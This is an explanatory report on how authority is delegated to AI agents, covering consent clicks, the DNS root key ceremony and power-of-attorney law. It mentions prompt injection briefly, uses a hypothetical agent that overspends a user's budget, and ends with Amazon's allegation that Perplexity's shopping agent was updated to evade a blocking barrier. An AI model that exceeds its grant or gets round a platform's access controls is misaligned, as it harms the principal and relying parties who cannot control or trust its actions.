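# Trust ceremonies for delegating authority to AI agents

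## What a delegation ceremony is and what it is for

A delegation ceremony is a fixed procedure by which one party gives another the authority to act in its name. Examples include signing a power of attorney (a document that authorises someone to act for the signer) in front of a notary, and pressing "Allow" when an app asks to read an online calendar. These procedures combine human steps, such as reading, signing or watching someone else sign, with technical ones, such as issuing a key or checking a credential. They exist largely because a third party, such as a bank, will later have to decide whether to honour what the delegate does.

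Delegation ceremonies have become more important with the arrival of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, accounts or websites on a person's behalf. An agent that books travel or answers mail needs authority over that person's accounts, and people currently grant it through procedures that lawyers and engineers designed for human deputies and ordinary software.

### The parties to a grant

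Suppose Ana asks an AI agent to book a conference trip to Lisbon for at most 900 euros by Friday. The agent needs access to her calendar to see which days she is free, her email to find the conference registration, and a payment card.

Ana is the principal, the person whose authority the agent exercises. The relying parties are those that must decide whether to accept the agent's act as Ana's. Here they are the airline, the hotel, the bank that issued the card, and the companies that host her calendar and mail. The grant is Ana's act of giving the agent authority, together with the limits on that authority.

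Ana's request is limited to one trip, one sum and one day, but the access an agent uses to carry it out can extend beyond those limits. Unless someone narrows it, access to her mailbox covers every message, including password-reset links for her other accounts. Her card number works at almost any merchant, up to the card's limit. The airline never heard Ana's request and receives only an order for a seat, with whatever evidence of authority accompanies it.

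That evidence has to settle three separate matters, which *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines as follows. Authentication confirms an entity's identity, for example that it is Ana or Ana's agent. Authorization determines which actions that identity may perform and which resources it may access. Auditability lets all parties inspect the claims and credentials and verify that nobody has altered them, so Ana and the airline can later establish who allowed what.

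A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the agent buys a business-class seat for 1,400 euros, the bank may have authenticated the card correctly, but authorization failed because nobody checked the price against Ana's limit. And if the only record of that limit is a chat message on the agent provider's server, Ana may struggle to prove to the bank that she set it. South and colleagues therefore want a relying party to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action. They propose a signed delegation credential to carry this information.

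### Delegation, impersonation, instruction and gift

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), points out that a delegator assigns responsibility and authority as well as work, which brings in accountability for the outcome. When Ana has a search engine list flights, she delegates nothing of consequence, but she does once the agent can commit her money.

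The crudest way to get the trip booked is for Ana to give the agent her passwords. The agent then logs in as Ana, which is impersonation. The relying party can't tell the agent from Ana, so it gives the agent all her powers and enforces none of the limits she had in mind. She can withdraw the authority only by changing her passwords, and the access log records both her actions and the agent's under her name.

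South and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical medical case. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials that don't mention its limitations, and the portal gives it the physician's full access. One of the records is a video assessment, which the text-only agent cannot process. The agent adds a standard caveat that it did not use all the available information, but no one notices it, and the physician may make a misinformed treatment decision. If the portal's operators had known that the agent could only process text, they could have flagged the video for human review. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a proposal from two Huawei researchers, requires agents to have their own identity and to operate only under a user's delegation.

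An instruction in a prompt is weaker than a grant, even when the words are identical. Ana could paste her card number into the chat and add "stay under 900 euros". South and colleagues object that the budget then depends on the reliability of the model, which may act unexpectedly or succumb to an attack. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. South and colleagues propose instead that Ana authorise the agent to buy on specific booking services that store the card securely and enforce a spending limit. If a confused or manipulated agent tries to spend 1,400 euros there, the service refuses the purchase. Ana can still use the prompt for preferences, such as her dislike of early flights, but it is a poor place for the only limit on her card.

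Delegation also differs from a gift in that it does not transfer ownership. A Virginia court held in 1895 that a valid gift requires a delivery that makes the transfer irrevocable (the decision is reprinted in part in *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of an open contracts textbook from CALI). Ana's 900 euros remain hers until she or her agent spends them, and she can revoke the grant before then.

### Ellison: the person as part of the system

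This technical sense of "ceremony" comes from computer security. A protocol is a fixed sequence of messages between machines, and engineers have mature methods for checking whether an eavesdropper or forger could break one. Security researcher Carl Ellison extended the idea to people in his 2007 paper *Ceremony Design and Analysis*, the abstract of which is quoted in a Shostack + Friends blog post of the same title and year. He credited the word "ceremony" to his Intel colleague Jesse Walker. His ceremonies have human nodes as well as computer nodes, and the links between them include user interfaces, conversation and the handing over of physical objects that carry data.

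Protocol designers call anything outside their sequence of messages "out-of-band", and in their proofs they generally assume it goes well. Ellison wrote, "What is out-of-band to a protocol is in-band to a ceremony." Designers can therefore design and analyze the human steps with variants of the techniques they use for protocols.

This changes the list of things that can go wrong. When Ana connects the agent to her mail, an analyst of the protocol asks whether the credential reaches the right server and whether anyone could copy it on the way. An analyst of the ceremony also includes Ana in the diagram as a component with known properties. She is looking at a small screen and will probably read two lines and skip twenty. She cannot reliably compare long strings of digits, and she cannot tell the real consent page from a good copy unless some visible detail differs. If the procedure is secure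 only when she does something people in her position rarely do, the design is at fault, and telling her to be more careful will not fix it.

Ellison's definition of a ceremony covers every application with a user interface and every workflow. For delegation, it is more useful to define a ceremony narrowly, as a fixed procedure with both human and technical steps by which someone grants authority or uses a key. The human node is a weak point in the method. Engineers can determine a computer's behaviour from its specification, but predicting Ana's behaviour requires evidence about what people actually do, and the analysis can be no better than that evidence.

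### Fuller: what a formality is for

Ellison's approach helps to find where a procedure breaks. Lawyers have worked for much longer on what such procedures are supposed to achieve. The best-known American answer is Lon Fuller's 1941 article "Consideration and Form". Consideration is the "something in exchange" that courts look for before they enforce a promise. In the article's opening pages, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*, Fuller separated objections to what a promise contains from objections to how the promisor made it. The second kind includes objections that the promise was impulsive or that its proof rests on somebody's memory. Fuller thought that "some formality or ceremony", such as a seal, would remove these objections.

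Fuller gave formalities three functions, which he called evidentiary, cautionary and channeling. In Duncan Kennedy's summary in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* (2000), a form provides good evidence of what the parties agreed, makes them think carefully beforehand, and draws a very clear line between binding and non-binding promises so that people can organise their behaviour around it. CALI lists deterrence separately from caution, and Mason (2022), in a treatise on signatures, adds protection and record-keeping, but these additions look mostly like subdivisions of Fuller's three.

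Fuller was writing about promises between two parties. A grant of authority differs because it can bind Ana to acts she never performed herself. If anything, that makes the three functions more important.

Suppose Ana signs a paper authorising her brother to collect a parcel of documents from her bank, and a neighbour witnesses it. The paper records the terms, and the neighbour can later testify that it was Ana who signed and that she seemed to know what she was doing. Finding a witness takes some effort, which gives Ana time to reconsider. The formality also makes it clear to everyone present that this is more than conversation. Open Casebook reprints a 1933 passage in which the legal philosopher Morris Cohen attributed signing papers and shaking hands on a bargain to a "fundamental human need for formality and ceremony". In Cohen's account, people use such acts to make sharp distinctions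 that would otherwise be hard to see.

If Ana clicks "Allow" to let the agent read her mail, the provider's log can record the exact second, the account and the list of permissions, which is more than most witnesses remember. But the log does not establish who was holding the phone or what that person understood.

The click does much less to make her pause, because it takes almost no effort, however long the document is. *Getting a Bad Wrap* (2025), an analysis of online contract cases in California, opens with someone buying socks who notices a line about terms and conditions, considers reading them, and completes the purchase without doing so. The buyer has still entered a contract, and may not remember the notice afterwards.

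The click works very well as a channeling marker for the software, because it produces a credential in a standard format that the relying party's systems can process without ambiguity. For Ana, little about the click marks the moment she gave away access to her correspondence, since she uses the same gesture to accept cookies and turn on notifications.

The history of the seal suggests how a form can keep its effect after it stops making people deliberate. Melvin Eisenberg, in a 1982 article that CALI excerpts, describes the original seal as a ritual of hot wax and a physical object that stood for its owner, which ensured both deliberation and proof. Over time, most American states came to accept a printed device, or just the printed initials "L.S.", and few signers had any idea what the letters meant. The seal kept its legal effect for a while after the ritual was gone, but by the time Eisenberg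 wrote, about two-thirds of the states had changed by statute the rule that a seal makes a promise enforceable. The consent click has started out similarly, since it has its full technical effect whether or not anybody stops to think.

More formality is not always the remedy. Kennedy notes that whoever omits a required form suffers "the sanction of nullity", however clear the intention was. Similarly, a mail provider will reject Ana's agent if she never completed the consent screen, even if she clearly wants it to have access. Fuller also saw that a situation can itself serve the purpose of a formality. When Ana books a flight herself, she compares fares, types in her card number and sees the total before she pays, and these steps make her think. Delegation removes them, so any caution they prompted has to come from the grant or from a later confirmation.

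### Why AI agents strain the older procedures

Older procedures work best when the person granting authority can roughly foresee what the deputy will do. Ibrahim and Li say much of the difficulty with AI agents arises because nobody fully specifies their behaviour in advance. An agent decides what to do as it reads documents and tool outputs, so it takes some actions that no one listed when defining the scope of the grant (the actions, resources and amounts it covers). Ana will expect the agent to search for flights, but she may not expect it to write to the conference organisers asking for a discount, and the instruction "book the trip" does not make clear whether it may.

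An agent's speed makes this worse. A human assistant might need an afternoon to make a dozen doubtful decisions, and Ana could notice after the second. An agent may make them all while she is reading one email. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the management term "span of control", the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise, and argue that it is crucial to establish how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue. Asking Ana more questions is an imperfect fix, because people consider requests less carefully as they receive more of them, which is known as consent fatigue.

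Agents can also pass work on. Ana's agent might give the hotel search to a second agent, which uses a third to pay. The usual safeguard is attenuation, in which each agent passes on only part of the authority it holds. Ibrahim and Li require every delegation along a chain to narrow in this way. Attenuation limits what each agent may do, but it doesn't ensure that the work still serves its original purpose. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when each agent in a chain complies with anything that does not trigger a hard prohibition, a slight misreading of the original intent can spread downstream unquestioned. The last agent in Ana's chain could book a good hotel in Lisbon for under 900 euros but get the week wrong.

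Researchers disagree about how much new technology delegating to an agent requires. South and colleagues extend existing protocols because they think authorising an agent need not differ much from authorising a calendar app, though it takes more care. Ibrahim and Li consider those protocols ill-suited. A token, the digital credential that a service accepts as proof of a grant, can't be changed once a server issues it, and a chain of agents would need tokens nested inside tokens. They would instead treat delegation as a contractual relation whose conditions the system checks at each request, for example that an agent may read an employee's mail only from inside the company network. They support the design with formal proofs and with benchmarks on large synthetic permission models. These address whether the checks are sound and how efficiently they run, but not whether ordinary people can write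 sensible conditions. The existing protocols look adequate for a single agent handling a single trip, but the argument for replacing them grows stronger as chains of agents get longer.

### Four questions for any grant

Under either approach, a grant has to specify what the agent may do, when its authority ends, how the principal can withdraw that authority, and when the agent must stop and ask.

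Ana answers these questions badly in her request. She gives a destination and a sum, but doesn't say whether the 900 euros must cover the hotel or whether the agent may send mail or only read it. Her Friday deadline applies only to the booking, so the agent would still have access to her mailbox on Saturday. She hasn't said how she can cancel the task, and closing the chat window may well leave the card authorisation in place. Nor has she said which steps need her approval. Tomašev and colleagues offer a starting point, proposing stricter controls on tasks whose effects can't be reversed. By that standard, sending an email or buying a non-refundable fare needs stricter controls than drafting an email, which Ana can still discard.

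## Key ceremonies: witnessed signing and shared control

A signing key is one half of a pair of very large numbers. Its owner keeps this private key secret and uses it to sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the data changes. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with control of the private key signed exactly this data. It doesn't show who signed or whether they had the right to, so the value of a signature depends on how the owner controls access to the private key.

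One key can anchor trust for a whole system if its holder uses it to vouch for other keys. The Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns a name such as example.org into a numerical address, works this way. The root zone, at the top of the directory, lists the operators of endings such as .org. The root key signs a second key, the second key signs the root zone, and the root zone contains a fingerprint of the key for .org, which is used to vouch for the names below it. A resolver (a computer that looks up names for users) can check the whole chain starting from the root's public key. A thief with the root's private key could create a false chain that resolvers would accept.

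### Ceremony 60, step by step

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the DNS, allows the root key to be used only in a ceremony, normally held four times a year. Its affiliate PTI runs these ceremonies as part of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). The second key, or zone key, belongs to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. At each ceremony, PTI delegates authority to Verisign by authorising its key to sign the root zone for the next quarter.

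IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* documents the one that took place on 11 February 2026 in El Segundo, California. The participants had to authorise the zone key for April to June and introduce a backup hardware module. The timetable allowed five hours, with the next day in reserve. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out who must take part. The root key sits inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs data without releasing the key, and using it takes at least seven people in four roles. A signing runs roughly as follows:

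1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness together open the safe room.
2. Two safe controllers open the safes that hold the hardware modules and the officers' credentials.
3. At least three of seven crypto officers unlock their deposit boxes inside the safe, each with a physical key that the officer keeps between ceremonies. The boxes contain smartcards in tamper-evident bags.
4. The administrator sets the clock of the signing computer by hand. The computer has no network connection.
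5. The participants insert three officers' cards into the module, one at a time, to activate the root key.
6. They load Verisign's request from removable media. PTI has already confirmed the file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) with Verisign over a separate channel, such as the telephone.
7. The module signs the request. Enough officers must stay in the room for as long as the module is active.

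The cards also need a PIN, but IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 for every card and publishes it. The protection comes from the custody of the cards, boxes and safes. The officers are members of the internet community who are not affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, so the operator's staff cannot complete an ordinary signing alone.

PTI divides each quarter into nine slots of about ten days and signs a separate set of keys for each slot. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so signatures for neighbouring slots overlap. The ceremony must take place at least 33 days before the quarter starts, and Ceremony 60 took place 49 days before. Verisign can then run the root zone for three months without the officers, but its authority expires after that unless they return.

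The signing itself is quick. Going by the timestamps in the log names, Ceremony 60's three signing runs began within about twelve minutes of one another. One continued the current phase of a key replacement then under way. The other two produced signatures in advance, in case Verisign needed to back out of the replacement.

Scripts for these ceremonies are very detailed. Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018), written for a different organisation's ceremony, has a space beside each step for initials and the time. Whoever opens the safe logs each item they remove and puts the equipment where all participants can see it.

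In *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, IANA invites the public to read the draft script for the root key ceremony and watch a live broadcast, since the room has space for only a few observers. After Ceremony 60, IANA published the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, the logs and the signing computer's operating system. The officers both hold keys and act as witnesses, and *Trusted Community Representative Roles* describes them as attesting to the community about how the ceremony went. Remote viewers can see whether people follow the script, but they have to rely on the published software and logs for what happens inside the module.

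Outside auditors check the operation every year. IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions, for the period ending in November 2025. That is good evidence that PTI follows its own controls, though an audit can't measure how likely the people involved are to collude.

### The arithmetic of three in seven

A low threshold makes it easier for a small group to misuse the key, while a high one means that a few absences, such as those caused by cancelled flights, can prevent a signing.

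Suppose each of the seven officers is corruptible with probability 5%, independently of the others. The chance that three or more are corruptible is one minus the chance that none, one or two are:

1 − (0.95⁷ + 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ + 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.0038

The 7 and the 21 count the ways of choosing one or two officers out of seven. The result is about 0.4%. Now suppose that each officer can attend with probability 90%. The chance that two or fewer come is:

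0.1⁷ + 7 × 0.9 × 0.1⁶ + 21 × 0.9² × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.00018

This is about 0.02%. The same sums for other thresholds show how one risk falls as the other rises:

| Officers needed, out of seven | Chance that enough are corruptible | Chance that too few attend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 266 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 5 | 1 in 166,000 | 1 in 39 |
| 7 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 in 2 |

PTI uses a five-of-seven threshold for a separate group, the recovery key share holders, whose cards can restore the root key from an encrypted backup. The higher threshold makes sense for this group because they rarely need to meet, and a delay in assembling them matters less than at a quarterly signing.

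A 0.4% chance of a corruptible trio would be uncomfortably high if the officers were the only safeguard. PTI aims for a chance below one in a million that a colluding group can form, also assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The chance falls because the group would also need the other four people in the ceremony. PTI appoints two possible controllers for each of the two safe positions. If there were also two possible administrators and two possible witnesses, the chance of finding a corruptible person for every position, along with three corruptible officers, would be about one in three million. With five candidates for each of those last two roles, it would rise to about one in 550,000 and miss the target. Adding staff to a role makes it easier to fill on the day but also gives an attacker more people to approach.

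All these figures depend on the officers being independent, meaning that the chance of one being corrupt or absent is the same whether or not the others are. Choosing officers from separate organisations makes this more plausible, since no single employer can pressure them all, but one government or criminal group could still pressure several. Attendance is even more likely to be affected by a shared cause. If there is a 1% chance of an event that keeps every officer at home, the chance of a failed ceremony is at least 1%, more than fifty times the figure in the table.

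### When the ceremony cannot go to plan

In February 2020, a jammed safe in El Segundo delayed a ceremony by a few days. Delays of that length do little harm because of the 33-day margin, and PTI also keeps a second fully equipped site in Culpeper, Virginia.

The pandemic was harder, because it affected all the officers at once. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that remote attendance had to replace in-person ceremonies, and that normal ones resumed only in 2022. In April 2020 the operator added a scenario to the plan that is now IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025). If experts foresee a long disruption, PTI may sign for a longer period than usual, store the extra signatures securely and release them to Verisign as needed. Executives at both organisations must agree. Caution is warranted because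 each stored signature is authority that someone could later use without assembling any officers.

The same procedure covers officers who cannot travel. They can send their deposit-box keys ahead in tamper-evident packaging. If there is no time for that and the existing signatures are about to expire, staff may drill the boxes open while filming. This weakens the three-of-seven rule, because in an emergency PTI can get at the cards without the officers' keys, and the PIN is public. The officers mainly prevent secret use of the root key. This seems deliberate, since IANA describes "undetected" theft, tampering or unauthorised use as completely unacceptable.

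### Replacing the root key

Replacing the key is harder than using it, because every resolver that checks signatures needs the new public key first. Most resolvers add it automatically. The root zone lists the new key under the old key's signature, and a resolver accepts the new key after finding it there for 30 days.

ICANN scheduled the first replacement of the root key for October 2017. According to Wessels and Arends, the reports that some resolvers send about the keys they hold were noisy and sometimes contradictory. ICANN postponed the replacement by a year and used the time to contact software developers and operators who had not updated. The replacement went ahead on 11 October 2018, and four days later ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption.

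A second replacement was due after three years, but the pandemic delayed it. PTI then had to retire a key it had generated in 2023 because the manufacturer was ending support for the hardware that protected it. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* dates the successor's creation to 26 April 2024. The new key appeared in the root zone in January 2025, and by July 2026 more than 95% of reporting resolvers trusted it.

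The switch took place on 11 October 2026, as planned. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter article from that week, reported no known major outages. It described an administrator whose older Ubuntu mail servers could no longer look up signed domains, and an ASUS router owner whose firmware contained only the old key. ICANN declared the change complete on 15 October while it assessed reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. PTI plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and can reverse the replacement until then. It plans to delete the old key's private half in April.

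Relying parties can be slow to update their trusted keys even when the process goes well. According to Wessels and Arends, about 3.5% of reporting resolvers in July 2026 still held the original 2010 key, which ICANN had revoked in 2019.

### Key-signing parties

Users of PGP, an encryption program released in 1991, developed a much more informal ceremony. At a key-signing party, people bring identity documents and a printed fingerprint of their public key. They check one another's documents and key fingerprints, and later sign the keys they have checked. If Ana trusts Ben's judgement and Ben has signed Chloe's key, Ana has some reason to believe the key is Chloe's, even though the two women have never met.

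Ben's signature on Chloe's key vouches for her identity but gives her no authority to read his mail or spend his money. At the root ceremony, by contrast, the signature gives Verisign's key a new power, because resolvers now accept what that key signs. Like Ben's PGP signature, a credential that shows only that an agent belongs to Ana authenticates the agent but does not authorize it to do anything.

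### What carries over to AI agents

Requiring several approvers makes sense for rare grants that could do serious damage, such as letting an agent pay suppliers from a company's main account, but it would be absurd for Ana's trip to Lisbon. If two of three finance managers must agree, then with the same assumed rates as before, the chance that enough managers are corruptible to approve a bad grant falls from 5% with a single manager to about 0.7%. The chance that too few are available also falls, from 10% to 2.8%.

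The calculation covers dishonest approvers, but honest ones can all make the same mistake. If all three managers read the same summary written by the agent, one misleading sentence could fool them all. PTI guards against a similar problem by confirming the hash of Verisign's request over a separate channel. The managers could likewise check the payment limit in the bank's own settings before approving it.

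A written script should transfer easily, since a company can decide beforehand who checks what and in which order. Preparing a way to back out, as the participants did at Ceremony 60, also looks worth copying. Before switching the agent on, the managers could test that they can cut off its access. The public record transfers only in part. ICANN can broadcast its ceremony because the key sets it signs are meant for publication, but a grant of authority over someone's mailbox or bank account contains private details. A record that the principal, the relying party and an auditor can inspect would serve most of the same purpose.

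A root ceremony takes at least seven people much of a day and is held four times a year. A similar ceremony could be used to grant or expand an agent's standing authority, but it would be far too slow for approving each action the agent takes under that authority.

The officers also know more about what they are authorising than Ana does. They approve specific keys, which they can check against the request. They don't see everything that follows, though, because Verisign uses its key to sign new versions of the root zone every day for the next three months. This is tolerable because the key signs only root-zone records, and PTI validates requested changes to them before Verisign makes them. Access to Ana's mailbox is much broader. Witnesses could confirm that she granted it, but they couldn't predict what the agent will write any better than she could.

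## Power of attorney and the legal standing of an AI agent

A key ceremony works well when the key has only a few uses. The law of agency deals with deputies who have much more freedom, such as a son who runs his mother's finances for years. It controls them partly through formalities at the start, but mostly through duties they must answer for afterwards.

American statutes now usually call the holder of a power of attorney an agent, but the older word "attorney" avoids confusion with AI agents. Most attorneys in this sense are family members, not lawyers. The main American model is the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), whose statutes US states can enact, often with changes. The Act covers money and property but leaves health care to other laws.

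### Making a power of attorney

If Ana gives her brother a general power of attorney, he can manage broad areas of her affairs, such as her bank accounts, investments and taxes. A limited power might only let him sign the papers for the sale of one flat. A durable power stays in force if Ana can no longer manage her affairs. A springing power takes effect only on a future date or event, most often her incapacity. One document can combine these features.

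Under the Uniform Act, a power is durable and takes effect at once unless it states otherwise. In a 2002 survey that NCCUSL cites, 61% of the lawyers said their clients preferred immediate powers, while 23% said their clients preferred springing powers, which take effect only when a specified event happens. The drafters think anyone Ana trusts with a springing power should be trustworthy enough to hold an immediate one. A springing power also needs somebody to decide that the event has happened. Ana can name that person, and if she names no one, a doctor or psychologist can certify that she is impaired. The Act allows her to name the holder of the power, which would be a poor choice if the holder is an AI agent, since the agent would then decide when its own authority began.

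The Act requires only a signature. Notarisation is optional, but it creates a presumption that the signature is genuine, and the Act's protections for banks and other third parties apply only to notarised documents. This gives Ana a strong reason to see a notary.

A general grant of authority leaves out some powers because they are too dangerous. Unless the document expressly allows it, Ana's brother can't make gifts from her property, change her trust, alter who receives an account when she dies, or hand his authority to someone else. The Act's optional form lists these powers separately under a warning, and the principal initials only the ones she wants to give. The warning and separate initials serve Fuller's cautionary function for the powers where a mistake would do the most harm.

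England and Wales require more formalities before the power can first be used. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a lasting power of attorney needs a certificate provider, either someone who has known the principal well for at least two years or a professional with relevant skills. This person certifies that the principal understands the document and that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to obtain it. The principal can also name people to be notified before registration so that they can object. The attorney signs the form too. Nobody can use the power until the Office of the Public Guardian, a government agency, has registered it.

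The certificate provider has to judge what the principal understood, whereas a notary mainly establishes who signed. An ordinary consent click includes no check of the user's understanding.

### Duties and abuse

An attorney who accepts the role under the Uniform Act takes on three duties that the power of attorney cannot remove. He must follow Ana's reasonable expectations as far as he knows them, and otherwise serve her best interest. He must also act in good faith, which the Act defines as "honesty in fact", and stay within the scope of his authority.

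Other duties apply unless Ana changes them. Her brother must be loyal, avoid conflicts of interest that would impair his judgement, act with the care and competence usual for attorneys in his position, and keep records of every receipt, payment and transaction. If Ana asks for an account of these, he has 30 days to provide it or explain the delay. If he breaks the rules, he must restore her property to the value it would otherwise have had and repay any legal costs he charged to her. Ana can agree in advance to excuse some breaches, but never dishonesty or reckless indifference to her interests.

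These formalities don't stop a determined thief, because they apply only to the signing and the theft usually comes later. Theft is also hard to count, because the victims often can no longer read their own bank statements. The available evidence is mostly the experience of professionals. More than 70% of those who answered NCCUSL's survey of lawyers wanted the law to include safeguards and penalties against abuse, which shows they were worried but doesn't measure how often abuse occurs. Denzil Lush, a retired senior judge of the Court of Protection in England, said publicly in 2017 that he would never sign a lasting power of attorney himself. He preferred court-appointed deputies, who must file accounts and provide a financial bond.

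Under the Uniform Act, Ana's spouse, parents, descendants, likely heirs and caregiver can all ask a court to review her brother's conduct, as can anyone else with a sufficient interest in her welfare. According to the official comment, such a petition may often be the only way to detect and stop abuse of an incapacitated principal. If Ana still has capacity, she can have the petition dismissed.

The Act's drafters also advise against appointing two attorneys as a remedy. By default each can act alone, so Ana would have two people to monitor, and they might work against each other. Requiring them to agree would slow everything down, including paying Ana's monthly bills.

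### When a bank may rely on the document

A power of attorney is of little use if banks won't accept it. In the 2002 survey, 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting a power accepted, and 17% reported frequent difficulty. Banks have an incentive to refuse because they can lose money by paying the wrong person, while a refusal mostly inconveniences someone else.

The Uniform Act changes these incentives in two ways. A bank that accepts a notarised power in good faith can rely on it even if Ana has revoked it or her brother is exceeding his authority, provided the bank has no actual knowledge of the problem. It doesn't have to investigate, though it may ask him to certify facts under penalty of perjury. The bank also has only seven business days to accept the document or request a certification, a translation or a legal opinion, and five more to decide after it receives what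 it requested. If it refuses without a valid reason, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the legal costs. Valid reasons include a good-faith belief that the brother lacks authority, and a report of suspected abuse to the authorities.

This moves much of the risk onto Ana. A photocopy generally has the same effect as the original, so she can't end the power by tearing up the original. If her brother shows a copy to a bank that doesn't know she has revoked the power, his transaction still binds her. The drafters accepted this risk because a power of attorney would be of little use if every bank had to investigate it.

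### Why software cannot hold the power

Could Ana name her AI agent in such a document? Under current American law she almost certainly can't. The argument runs as follows:

1. Legal agency is a relationship between persons, in which the agent owes duties to the principal.
2. A "person" here is a human being or an entity that can hold rights and owe obligations.
3. An AI system can do neither.
4. An AI system therefore cannot be a legal agent, and is an instrument of whoever uses it.
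5. The law attributes the acts of an instrument to its user.
6. A contract that the AI agent makes for Ana therefore binds Ana.

The first two premises come from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of the common law. The Restatement also draws the conclusion in step 4, describing computer programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. The Uniform Act also defines an agent as a person, and its definition of "person" includes individuals, corporations and "any other legal or commercial entity".

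The third premise is a fact about present law, and legislators could change it, as they did when they gave corporations legal personality. Giving AI systems legal personality would not help Ana much by itself. An attorney's duties matter because a court can take his savings or jail him for perjury. An AI system with legal personality but no assets could owe her money and never pay it.

The duties could also fall on the company that provides the AI agent. A corporation is a person under the Uniform Act, so the company could hold the power and use its software to carry it out. The Act's definitions may be broader than drafters of consent screens expect. A power of attorney can be any electronic record that grants authority to act in the principal's place, whatever its title, and a signature can be an electronic symbol or process. A click that authorises a company to act for Ana might therefore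 meet the formal requirements. But it is doubtful that a court would read an ordinary app permission that way, and the provider would probably argue that it only supplies a tool and does not act for anyone.

Step 5 needs separate legal support because step 4 doesn't establish that Ana must honour everything her instrument does. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has enacted, provides part of that support. It allows automated systems to form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed their actions.

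UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) has explicit rules for attributing an automated system's actions to a person. UNCITRAL is the United Nations commission that drafts trade laws for countries to adopt, so the text binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attribution. If they haven't, the actions are attributed to the person who used the system to carry them out. That person cannot escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

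### When the agent does something unexpected

The word "instrument" fits a vending machine, whose owner sets the price of each drink, better than it fits an AI agent like Ana's, which chooses a hotel that nobody specified in advance. UNCITRAL acknowledged in a working paper that it can be hard to explain what an autonomous system did or to trace its actions to any party's will. The Model Law nevertheless covers systems that behave non-deterministically.

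Attribution is better defended as a rule about who should bear a risk than as a fiction that Ana made the agent's choices. She chose the agent, set its task and expected to benefit, while the airline saw only an order. If the airline had to prove that she had wanted each detail, it would have little reason to accept automated orders.

Ana has less protection with an AI agent than she would have with a human deputy. In the earlier example, she allows 900 euros and the agent buys a business-class seat for 1,400. If her brother had done this under a notarised power of attorney, the airline could probably have relied on the document, but he would have owed Ana compensation for exceeding his authority. If an AI agent does it, the purchase can also bind her, but the agent owes her nothing. She would have to claim against the agent's provider under its contract or general liability law, and the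 contract may limit what she can recover.

Under Article 8, an optional part of the Model Law, the airline can't rely on the purchase if Ana could not reasonably have expected it and the airline knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. An order for forty seats in the name of one passenger might meet both conditions. A single business-class seat at the published price probably would not, because the airline would have no reason to think anything was wrong.

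Agency law addresses a similar question with the doctrine of apparent authority. A human agent who lacks actual authority can still bind the principal if the third party reasonably believes he has it, and if that belief comes from something the principal said or did. The Restatement notes that apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. The doctrine fits badly here because software is not legally an agent, but it is still useful to consider what Ana did to make the airline think the order was hers. Giving the agent her account and card is probably enough for an ordinary ticket, but it is weaker evidence that she wanted to sell her flat.

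Ana is in a stronger position under all these rules if the airline can see her limit. If the agent presents it in a credential with the order, as South and colleagues propose, the airline should know that a 1,400-euro purchase is unauthorised.

Businesses could also settle such points by contract. The European Law Institute, a legal research body, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. A working draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), would extend the approach to dealings between companies, but the Institute has not yet approved it.

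### When the platform objects: Amazon v. Perplexity

A relying party may refuse to deal with an agent even if the user has authorised it. Amazon has been trying to do this through a lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an optional agent called the Assistant.

The way the Assistant works was decisive. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that when a user asks for a product, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which return navigation instructions. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon.

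Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise such products. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to evade the barrier.

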